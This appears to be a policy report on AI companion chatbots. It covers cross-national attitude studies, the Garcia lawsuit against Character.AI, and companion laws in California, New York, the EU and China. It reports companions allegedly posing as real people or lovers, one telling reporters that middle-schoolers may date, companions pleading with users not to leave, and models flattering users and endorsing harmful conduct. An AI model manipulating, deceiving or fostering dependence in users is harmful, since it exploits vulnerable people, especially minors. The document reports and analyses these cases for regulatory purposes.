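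In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) used two economic games in which players choose between their own interest and mutual benefit. Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with people, while Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. *Philosophy*, a press release from LMU Munich, attributes this to guilt, which Japanese participants felt equally whether they had exploited a person or a machine. A person can treat a machine fairly without wanting to be its friend, so this result is compatible with the Japanese dislike of one humanlike chatbot.

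### How the rival explanations hold up

Yam and colleagues set out the religious explanation most fully. They combine the familiar argument about animism in the East with the claim that Christianity taught that humans are unique, so Westerners see machines as outsiders and possible threats. Some of the evidence fits, as Chinese and Japanese participants in the three-country study scored higher than Americans on animism. *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* also cites animism to explain why Chinese participants rated a service robot as more humanlike than Americans did.

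But several findings don't fit this explanation. Chinese participants scored higher on animism than Japanese ones, although Japan is the usual example of an animist culture. Indonesia, which is mostly Muslim, and Brazil, which is mostly Christian, were among the countries where participants saw GPT-4o as most human, while Japan was not.

Religion had an unexpected effect within the West as well. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven Western countries and asked those who had used AI for emotional support what they thought of it. Religious users were more positive than non-religious ones, with little difference between Christians, Muslims and people of other faiths. If belief in human uniqueness put Christians off machines, they should have been less positive than non-believers. Yam and colleagues could reply that religious history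 shapes a whole society, including people who have stopped believing. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test on individuals.

The interdependent view of the self fits the averages in the survey by Ge and colleagues, including how much African Americans wanted a connection with AI. It is harder to reconcile with the results for Japan and South Korea. Cultural psychologists usually describe both countries as interdependent too, but their respondents resembled those in Germany and the United States in how human they found GPT-4o. Wanting a connection with AI is different from finding it humanlike, however, so these results don't settle whether the theory is right.

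Familiarity with technology explains less of the difference in national attitudes than one might expect. In the three-country study, Chinese participants reported more exposure to advanced technology than Japanese or American participants, who did not differ from each other. Anthropomorphism still accounted for part of the national differences when the researchers included exposure in the analysis, though they measured exposure with a single question. In the survey by Ge and colleagues, Chinese participants were the least familiar with AI but wanted connection with it most. National differences in exposure are also uncertain. Yam and colleagues cite one study in which Japanese people had more real-life experience of robots than Americans and another in which they had less personal contact with robots than Europeans.

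Experience with companions in particular may matter more. Folk and colleagues suggest that Chinese participants were more favourable than Japanese ones because social chatbots are more common in China. People may get used to the idea of companions through friends, news or fiction. Yam and colleagues cite research finding that Chinese and Japanese news reports on social robots were less negative than American ones. To test whether familiarity changes attitudes, researchers would need to compare people in the same country before and after companions became common there.

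Amat-Lefort and colleagues found little support for loneliness as another explanation, even though someone who lives alone has more reason to want a companion. Single users were less positive about emotional support from AI than married or partnered ones, and people of high socioeconomic status were the most positive. Only 17.6 per cent of users said they used AI for companionship against loneliness, compared with 49.4 per cent who used it to manage stress and anxiety. However, marital status is a poor measure of loneliness, because married people can also be lonely. A country with many one-person households might also have a small group of very lonely people who use companions heavily but hardly affect the national average. Comparisons between East Asia and the West have mostly not tested this.

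Anthropomorphism is the best-supported part of the explanation for the differences that Folk and colleagues found, but the evidence mainly shows that it accompanies favourable attitudes. The evidence that it comes from religious tradition is weak.

### Polls in which East Asia divides

In 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 9,912 people in six places about "AI intimacy companions", a category that ranged from chatbots to sex dolls. GMA Network's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* gives the proportions who thought these would improve connection and sexual wellness in the next decade. The website of the seven-country survey, *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), gives the proportions who had used AI for emotional support in the three Western countries that both surveys covered:

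| | Expected AI companions to improve connection and sexual wellness | Had used AI for emotional support |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 50% | not surveyed |
| Hong Kong | 34% | not surveyed |
| Japan | 24% | not surveyed |
| United States | 20% | 31.5% |
| Germany | 15% | 24.6% |
| Britain | 9% | 59% |

A YouGov poll commissioned by Star X Gen, a media company in Tokyo, asked people whether AI companions would improve happiness through emotional support. The share who thought so was 4 percentage points higher in Japan than in the United States, but 26 points lower in Japan than in Indonesia. The United States was 11 points above Britain. The order of the countries fits YouGov's description of a profound split between Western and Asian markets, but the sizes of the gaps do not. Among people aged 18 to 24, 48 per cent thought AI companions would improve happiness this way, compared with about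 a quarter of those aged 55 and over. These answers are predictions, and a person may expect a product to make others happier while disapproving of it or not wanting to use it.

China and Japan also differ so much in their attitudes to AI in general that an average for "East Asia" would describe neither country. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), which covers more than 30 countries, agreement with a set of statements about AI was among the highest in China and among the lowest in Japan.

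YouGov's poll did not include South Korea, but the Korean research firm Embrain surveyed 1,000 people there aged 13 to 59 in February 2025, according to The Korea Herald. The Star's *AI chats feel ‘emotionally meaningful’* (2025) reports that 38 per cent of teenagers and 42 per cent of people in their twenties said they could have meaningful emotional exchanges with generative AI. Embrain surveyed only Koreans, so the poll cannot show whether they are more open to such exchanges than people elsewhere. Neither the poll nor the GPT-4o experiment, which placed South Korea beside Germany and the United States, gives much reason to assume that Koreans share the attitudes of Folk's Chinese participants.

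### Differences within countries, and between approval and use

Amat-Lefort and colleagues calculated how much a person's country mattered once they had taken age, religion, marital status, education, gender and socioeconomic status into account. They used the intraclass correlation, the share of the remaining variation that lies between countries:

ICC = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

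It was 4.2 per cent for perceived benefits, 5.0 per cent for willingness to use AI for support and 6.1 per cent for trust. Users in Britain and the United States were more positive than those in continental Europe, and the difference was statistically clear. American and Dutch users were furthest apart on willingness to use AI for support. Even so, on the scale of the researchers' model, a random American user would be more willing than a demographically similar Dutch user only about two times in three.

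The researchers conclude that demographics are the main source of variation, but a low ICC doesn't show that. Most of the remaining variation is between people of the same country, age and status, and may come from personality, past experience or other unmeasured factors. The ICC also covers only people in the West who had already used AI for emotional support. Differences between East Asia and the West may be larger, as they were in the survey by Ge and colleagues, where cultural group accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in the importance of connection. Even there, most of the variation was within the three groups.

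Approval of AI companions is also a poor guide to how much people use AI for emotional support. Britain had the lowest expectations of AI companions of the six places YouGov polled, but the highest use of AI for emotional support of the seven countries Amat-Lefort and colleagues surveyed. This is partly because the questions differed. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to cope with stress at work has used AI for emotional support, but may find the idea of an AI lover absurd. The British participants in the seven-country survey were also comparatively young, well educated and well off, so its figure of 59 per cent for Britain is probably too high for the country as a whole.

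Estimates of use vary widely, even when the questions sound alike. Across the seven countries, 28.9 per cent of participants had used AI for emotional support. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27 per cent of American adults who use the internet had social interactions with AI. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which covers more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, 67 per cent used AI for emotional support at least once a month. Differences in sample or wording can therefore produce larger gaps than most of those between countries.

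In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 54 per cent of respondents found AI companions for lonely people acceptable, but only 17 per cent accepted AI romantic partners and 11 per cent would consider having one. Folk's scenario described a friendship, so his Chinese participants' approval doesn't show that they would accept an AI romantic partner.

None of the comparisons between East Asia and the West followed people who were using a companion in their own lives. Folk and colleagues used imagined conversations, partly because ChatGPT was unavailable in China and because a chatbot might speak one language better than another. They acknowledge that Chinese and American participants might enjoy a real conversation equally and differ only in what they expect. The experiments with GPT-4o used real conversations, but participants talked about food for only four or five minutes, which is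 too short to amount to a relationship.

People may also want different rules for themselves and for others. In the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys, 73.1 per cent of respondents supported actively discouraging children from becoming attached to AI. Yet parents were more likely than other adults to use AI companions (54.5 per cent against 42.2 per cent) and were less strict about children's use. A law that keeps companions away from children could therefore have the support of many adults who use companions themselves.

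## Lawsuits and new laws in the United States and Europe, 2024 to 2026

American states passed laws on AI companions only after parents had sued over them. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, the Florida mother whose case Chinese policy discussions often cite, sued Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February. The European Union had already adopted a general AI law earlier in 2024.

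### The Garcia case

Setzer began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023, and his mother's complaint alleged that his mental health declined severely soon after. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she also alleged that the company designed the app to manipulate users and that the program "misrepresents itself as a real person" and as a lover. No court decided whether these allegations were true or whether the app caused his death.

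Garcia relied on old legal theories because there was no law on companions. Her claims included product liability, unjust enrichment, wrongful death and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She also alleged negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. She sued the company, its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which she said had helped develop the technology. Both founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and Google later rehired them, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026).

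The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of it to continue, including the claims for wrongful death, negligence and product liability. She dismissed the emotional distress claim because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough, and also dismissed the claims against Google's parent company, Alphabet. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) summarises the order.

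According to Law360, her ruling on product liability treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned faults in the app itself, but not where they concerned the "ideas or expressions" it contained. A missing age check is clearly a design fault, but a companion's affectionate manner is harder to classify because engineers design it and users encounter it in what the character says.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers a chatbot's output. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center. Futurism quotes her as writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". However, she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' output, so the defendants could have raised the free-speech defence again later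 in the case.

A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that they also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available, according to ABC 17 News. The settlements came before a jury could decide whether the app was defective or an appeals court could decide whether a companion's words are speech. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* had suggested that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs "false hope". The settlements don't show whether that is true, because companies settle both strong and weak claims.

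Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November, with a limit of two hours a day until then. Minors could still use the characters in other ways, such as making videos and stories. The company also announced new age checks. These changes went further than California's first companion law, which the governor had signed two weeks earlier.

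### What SB 243 requires

That law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Some of its duties protect every user, and others apply only if the operator knows a user is a minor.

| Subject | Users covered | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Everyone | State clearly that the companion is artificial, if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it human |
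| Disclosure | Known minors | State that it is AI in every case |
| Breaks | Known minors | Give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and that the companion is not human |
| Suicide and self-harm | Everyone | Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing harmful content, and refer users at risk to a crisis service |
| Sexual content | Known minors | Take reasonable measures against explicit images and against telling the minor to engage in explicit conduct |
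| Suitability | Everyone | Warn that companions may not be suitable for some minors |

The words "knows is a minor" weaken the law considerably, because an operator that never asks a user's age may never learn that the duties apply. The break reminder also applies only to continuing interactions, so a teenager who chats for two and a half hours every evening would not see one.

From 1 July 2027 operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, describing their protocols and stating how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. The office will publish the data, but the reports may not contain anything else, such as the number of users. The public would therefore not be able to tell whether a company with 10,000 referrals had many users in distress, very good detection or a large audience.

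Enforcement relies on private lawsuits. Anyone injured by a violation can seek a court order requiring a change, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If an operator skipped twenty reminders and a court counted each as a violation, an injured teenager could claim $20,000 without proving losses of that size. But the teenager would still have to show that the missing reminders caused an injury.

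New York's companion law took effect slightly earlier, on 5 November 2025, according to AlgeriaTech. Like California's, it requires a protocol for suicidal users, but its reminders that the companion isn't human cover adults too. Users see one at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so a bereaved parent in New York would have to sue under general law, as Garcia did.

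### Stricter rules for children

Both states passed much stricter laws in 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul said minors would lose access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends", LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bars twelve kinds of chatbot feature for minors. Several of the bans are uncontroversial, such as those on encouraging self-harm or secrecy. Others cover much of ordinary conversation, including flattery, personal opinions and unprompted questions about the user's emotions. The law also forbids a chatbot from implying that it has a professional relationship with a minor. A homework helper that wrote "As your tutor, I think you should revise fractions" could break both this rule and the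 one on personal opinions.

The twelve-hour limit on memory could cause a more serious problem because it also covers what minors write about their mental health. Read literally, it would stop a chatbot from taking into account a suicidal remark made the day before. California's new law avoids this by excluding information needed for a child's safety from its definition of persistent memory.

That law, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. It replaces the three-hour reminder with default limits that only a parent can change. Under these defaults, a child may chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and receives no push notifications. The daily limit covers all of one operator's chatbots, so a child could use another operator's for two more hours.

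SB 1119 also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming that it can feel emotion or has a special understanding of the child, and from praising the child excessively. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child direct access to a crisis line. The text lets the operator choose between these, although Lecher describes the provision as a requirement to alert parents.

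SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, but its own rules on chatbot behaviour do not start until 1 July 2027. New Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January, so the text published by GovBuddy appears to leave minors without the protection of either set of rules for six months. The suicide protocol would still apply.

In the same month, California's governor signed a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to DanvilleSanRamon. The state still allows fifteen-year-olds to have AI companions on their phones, within limits.

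### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

By July 2026, twelve states had passed some form of chatbot safety law in the absence of federal action, according to LaCasse. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry into how several leading chatbots affect children. It ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test their companions and make money from them. The FTC can issue such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

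The GUARD Act, a bipartisan bill introduced by Republican Senator Josh Hawley in October 2025, goes further than either state's law. It would ban AI companions for minors and require operators to verify every user's age. Two later bills are also bipartisan. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed a framework for safety, privacy and parental control in June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). A month later, Senators Kim and Husted proposed parental safeguards and a ban on romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

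In August 2026 a Senate committee approved four proposals on children's online safety, some of which cover chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes a coming clash with the House of Representatives, which had passed a package that several senators called "toothless". Democrats and Republicans evidently agree that children need protection from chatbots, but have found it harder to agree on how strict the rules should be.

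### The case that the laws protect too little

The American laws leave adults largely free to choose their companions. The rules on romance, flattery and daily limits apply only to minors, while adults mainly receive information and, in a crisis, a referral. The divorced man who talks to a companion for four hours a night and ignores his brother's calls would see a notice every three hours in New York. In California he might see none, because he already knows that the companion is software. He could sue if he came to harm, but he would have to show that the operator had broken a rule or sold a defective product, and his dependence alone would not be enough to prove either.

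Some of the evidence behind the laws protecting children applies equally to adults. In an analysis of SB 1119, the California Assembly's privacy committee cites a Stanford study in which AI models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than people did. A single conversation with a flattering model made participants less willing to repair a conflict with another person. If flattery distorts adults' judgement, there is a case for protecting them too. Legislators could answer that adults are entitled to flattering company, just as they are entitled to bad advice from friends.

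Critics also doubt that the children's laws are strong enough. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to write state rules that exempt some of their key products. OpenAI supported SB 1119. A coalition of trade associations opposed an earlier draft as too burdensome, while several children's groups wanted that draft strengthened.

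After June 2026, legislators made the bill's rules for chatbots stricter but weakened the means of checking that companies follow them. The final law restricts simulated romance and encouragement of emotional reliance, neither of which appears in the committee's summary of the June draft. The June draft required annual audits and gave researchers access to anonymised audit data. The final law requires an audit only every two years, with the first due by 2029, and omits the researchers' access. It also exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032, which probably covers most dedicated companion apps.

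Liability has its own limits. A lawsuit begins after someone has been harmed, and other companies may learn little from a confidential settlement about which design was at fault. Parents also need a lawyer willing to take the case. SB 1119 lets children and parents sue, but they must show serious distress to claim for emotional harm.

### The case that they restrict too much

The free-speech objection applies to both the lawsuits and the new laws. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, argues in its publication *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. It calls Judge Conway's treatment of the issue "cursory". By this argument, if parents generally cannot sue a novelist over a book's effect on a reader, they should not be able to sue over a chatbot's words.

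The comparison with a novel is incomplete because a chatbot can remember its user and reply at any hour. These differences support rules about memory, notifications and time limits. They are a weaker reason to restrict which sentiments a chatbot may express, as many of the rules in New York's law do.

Restrictions on sexual content for children are probably the easiest part of the new laws to defend in court. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld age checks in Texas for websites with sexual material that is obscene for minors. A ban on flattery or personal opinions would be harder to defend if courts eventually treat a chatbot's output as speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, and held that minors have free-speech rights too.

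Age checks also affect adults. In New York, an operator may offer the features barred to children only to users whose age it has checked, and it may not rely on a user's word. An adult who refuses the check must use the children's version. To limit the intrusion, operators must offer a choice of methods, including at least one that either works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and they must delete the information afterwards. California lets operators avoid individual checks by giving everyone the children's protections, but adults would then lose the romantic companions that the law otherwise allows.

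Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that many bills copy age verification, content restrictions and bans from social media laws, where they did not work. She prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. She also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork of rules that is hard to follow and fails to protect children. SB 1119 partly follows her recommendations by including extensive parental controls, but these do little for children with inattentive parents.

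The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* claimed that an earlier draft of New York's law would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools. That overstates the final law, which still lets a chatbot explain fractions to a minor in a neutral tone. But because the wording is broad and penalties reach $25,000 per violation, some companies may decide that excluding minors is safer than redesigning their products.

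JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who opposes strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not at fault. He argues that courts see the harm in front of them but not the benefits that AI brings to people who never appear in court. This is a reasonable concern about strict liability, but it has less force against negligence claims like Garcia's, in which a careful company has a defence.

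### What the EU's AI Act requires

Two general rules in the EU's AI Act apply to AI companions, although the Act has no section on them. The ban on harmful manipulation has been in force since 2 February 2025. The duty to tell users they are dealing with a machine started on 2 August 2026, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

Under the ban, regulators must establish all of the following about a companion:

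- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour, or do so in practice, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, the person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion that begs a user not to abandon it when he tries to cancel his subscription may well be manipulating him. But if he only pays for another month as a result, regulators would hardly call the fee significant harm. The case would be much stronger if similar pleas persuaded him to give up his medication. A companion that is merely warm and always available would probably not breach the ban, even if a user came to depend on it.

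The Act separately prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, if this is likely to cause significant harm. Children clearly qualify. Loneliness is not listed, although it may accompany old age or poverty. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

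European providers must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. California also has a general disclosure duty, but it applies only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the AI was human.

### Where Europe and the United States differ

The EU's ban on manipulation protects adults as well as children, whereas the strictest American rules protect only those under 18. Europe also relies more on regulators. Italy's data protection authority, for example, had suspended Replika without waiting for an injured user to sue. But the AI Act has no equivalent of California's daily limits or New York's ban on simulated friendship, so children in those two states will soon have more detailed protection than the Act gives European children. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling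 for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent.

California lets injured users sue under its companion laws, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. The EU is making lawsuits easier through its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A European parent suing over a new companion app would therefore not have to argue, as Garcia did, that an app can be a product.

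## China's rules on human-like AI, 2025 and 2026

China wrote a separate regulation for emotional AI that covers adults as well as children, and officials can enforce it without waiting for an injured user to sue. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other government bodies issued the final Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 July. The Measures apply to "human-like interaction services", meaning AI that imitates a person's traits and provides continuing emotional interaction.

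### Companion apps before the rules

Emotional AI products boomed in China in 2023, as companies began building them on large language models, according to China Newsweek's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026). The AI company MiniMax ran an app called Glow, and later ran Xingye in China and Talkie abroad. ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, has an app called Maoxiang.

General chatbots also offered companions. In ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao, users could create or choose "agents", customised characters with their own personality and conversation history. Some people modelled theirs on film characters, former partners or dead relatives. By May 2024 Doubao had 26 million monthly users and more than 8 million agents, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026).

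The apps attracted many users but earned little. In *拿什么养活 AI 伴侣？*, Wang Zhiyuan (2026) puts the combined monthly users of Xingye and Talkie at about 20 million. The two apps earned an average of about $5 per paying user, compared with $56 for MiniMax's productivity tool Hailuo AI. Maoxiang's monthly downloads on Apple devices fell from 2.64 million to 610,000. The decline began in the second half of 2025, so the draft rules cannot have started it.

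Sexual content had been a problem on companion apps for years. MiniMax removed Glow from several app stores in April 2023 over pornographic material, and its product manager said that 80 per cent of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with their companions, Sixth Tone reports. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the makers of another app, Zhumengdao, over vulgar content that harmed minors.

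Reporters who tested several apps in April and May 2026 could skip the "youth mode" with one tap. One character told them that middle school is not too early to start dating. Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) also reports that some apps charged users to unlock intimate scenes.

### The model of video games

China already restricted minors' use of other technology. Since 2021, gaming companies have been allowed to serve minors only between 8 and 9 pm on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Pupils may not use phones during school, and mobile internet providers must offer a "minor mode" that parents can turn on. The 2023 rules on generative AI mentioned addiction but named no measures against it, so, as Singer and Sheehan point out, the Interim Measures are the first to apply such restrictions to AI.

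The Measures adopt the minor mode, parental controls and spending limits from China's gaming rules, but not the fixed hours. Companion providers must offer a time-limit setting, but the Measures do not set the number of minutes for children. Unlike the gaming limits, which apply only to minors, the Measures also cover adults.

Gaming is also easier to regulate this way because officials can count hours. But a child who chats with a companion for twenty minutes a day may depend on it more than one who uses it all day on Saturday.

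### What the Measures require

The main articles, following the full translation by City-Yuwa, are these:

| Article | Subject | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Scope | Services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and style of communication and provide continuing emotional interaction |
| 6 | Encouraged uses | Culture, childcare, companionship for the elderly and support for particular groups |
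| 8 | Prohibited conduct | Among other things, excessive catering to users that induces dependence, and emotional manipulation that leads them into unreasonable decisions |
| 10 | Forbidden goals | Replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology, or inducing addiction or dependence |
| 13 | Crises | Comfort users in extreme distress; if someone's life is in danger or they face a major financial loss, intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact |
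| 14 | Minors | No virtual partners, relatives or similar intimate relationships; a minor mode with parental controls |
| 18 | Reminders | Tell users that they are talking to AI, repeat this prominently if they seem dependent, and remind everyone of the time after every two hours of continuous use |
| 19 | Exit | Stop promptly when the user asks to leave |
| 22 | Safety assessment | Assess the service and report to the provincial regulator at launch, after major changes, and at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users |
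| 30 | Penalties | Warnings, suspension and fines of 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

Article 8's clause on catering to users combines excessive catering, dependence or addiction, and damage to the user's real relationships. If a regulator has to establish all three, the clause protects a married man who stops talking to his wife better than a widow with no close friends, because the widow has few relationships for an AI companion to damage.

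Article 10 concerns a company's intent. A provider could still record how long conversations last, as Xiaoice's designers did, and deny that it wants users to become dependent. An official would have to find evidence of that aim in internal documents or infer it from the design. The exit rule in Article 19 is much easier to check, because the provider has broken it if a user types "stop" and the companion's reply is a plea for five more minutes.

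China's rules require a reminder for anyone who uses a service continuously for two hours. Sixth Tone and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describe it as a reminder for people who show signs of dependence, but the relevant article of the rules has no such condition. California requires a reminder after three hours, and only for known minors.

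The effect of the crisis rule in Article 13 depends heavily on the threshold a provider sets for flagging a user. Suppose an app has a million users, 100 of whom are in acute danger on a given day, and its detector finds 90 of them but wrongly flags one per cent of everyone else. The detector would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct. If the provider contacted a relative every time, thousands of families would receive a frightening call for no reason, and some users would stop confiding in the app. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more people in danger.

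The fines are small for large companies. The usual maximum is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), roughly what New York can charge for a single day under its first companion law. The maximum doubles if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes actual harm. An order to suspend new registrations or close the service would cost a company far more. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its safety assessment and filing, and may have to remove one that has not.

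### How the draft changed

The CAC accepted comments on its draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025), until 25 January 2026. The final text differs in several important ways:

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction | Only continuing emotional interaction, with exemptions for work, study, research and customer service |
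| Threats of suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and alerts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Minors | Emotional companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other human-like services only under 14 |
| Elderly users | No imitation of relatives or other specific people close to them | No such ban; guidance and risk warnings |
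| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The human takeover would have been expensive because providers would have needed trained staff at all hours. Singer and Sheehan cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. The final rule avoids that problem but still alerts a third person. If a teenager is distressed about her parents and trying to avoid them, the alert may still go to them.

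The draft's rule on training data worried the industry more. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that nearly all consumer AI products in China used conversations for training by default and let users opt out. If companies had to get separate consent from each user, they would get hardly any data. Singer and Sheehan predicted that the CAC would soften or remove the provision, and the CAC did soften it.

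The remaining protection may still cover much of what people tell a companion. Chinese law treats health information as sensitive, for example, so a company should need separate consent to train on a message about antidepressants, but probably not on one about heartbreak. Providers therefore have to separate the two kinds of message, which may appear in the same conversation.

The draft let guardians ask a provider to erase a minor's past conversations. Geopolitechs imagined a 16-year-old who had confided in one companion for years, until a parent had the whole history deleted with an email. The final Measures also omit this power, though they give users the right to copy and delete their data.

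Overall, the changes made the rules cheaper for companies to follow and stricter on minors' romantic and family-like relationships with AI. The CAC has not explained each change, so industry lobbying, practical difficulties and public comments could all have contributed. Dropping the ban on imitating relatives is the hardest change to explain. The ban might have protected elderly people from scams in which an AI imitation of their son asks for money, but it would also have stopped a widow from talking to a simulation of her husband.

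### How a regulator could detect emotional interaction

Hong Yanqing's two-out-of-three test, which he proposed while the rules were still a draft, can be written as a sum. Let R be 1 if emotion recognition is active, O be 1 if its result affects the output, and S be 1 if the style is empathetic in Hong's sense. Otherwise each is 0. An exchange counts as emotional interaction if

R + O + S ≥ 2

The three criteria are not independent, because a system cannot use the result of emotion recognition unless recognition is active. Whenever O is 1, R must be 1 as well. The test therefore amounts to

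R = 1 and (O = 1 or S = 1)

and no exchange can qualify without emotion recognition, however affectionate it is. Four invented systems show the consequences:

| System | R | O | S | Emotional interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that writes invoices | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| A girlfriend character that sends the same loving messages whatever the user writes | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| A customer-service bot that detects anger and offers a refund | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
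| A companion that detects sadness and consoles the user | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The test covers the refund bot but not the loving girlfriend, although people may well become attached to the girlfriend and hardly anyone would to the bot. If R includes emotional cues that a language model handles without a separate detector, nearly every modern chatbot meets the first criterion. If R excludes them, many companions may fall outside the test.

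The final text exempts customer service that involves no continuing emotional interaction, which excludes the refund bot. But Hong's criteria are now harder to apply, because they classify a single exchange and the Measures concern a continuing relationship. Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University told Science and Technology Daily, for *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), that long-term memory and an assigned role allow an agent to sustain an emotional relationship. A workable test would probably have to include both. A homework tutor with a name and a memory might then qualify if it regularly asked a pupil how she was feeling.

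### The missing technical standard

Chinese regulators often write general duties and leave the details to technical standards. For AI-generated content, the labelling rules and the matching standard took effect on the same day in September 2025. The standard for human-like services lagged behind the rules. By February 2026, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, had called for submissions. SESEC's *Agenda of SACTC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026) then listed "Basic Security Requirements" for these services as a proposed new project.

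When the Measures took effect in July, Fan Kefeng, vice-president of a national standards institute, still described supporting standards as a next step, according to Economic Information Daily's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026). On 26 November, Ma Yufei (2026) asked in *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* how a standard could turn duties such as "do not excessively cater to users" into testable parameters. TC260 had apparently not published a final standard by then.

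Ma explains that ordinary content checks do not work well here because the effect of an emotional reply depends on its intensity, frequency and timing, and because a companion's memory gives it growing influence over one person. "I missed you today" is harmless as a single message but may not be when it is sent every night at eleven to someone who has just tried to cut down on using the app. A reviewer who sees only one message could not tell the difference. Ma also asks who should have to meet the standard when one company trains the model, a second adjusts it, a third runs the app and a fourth builds it into a device.

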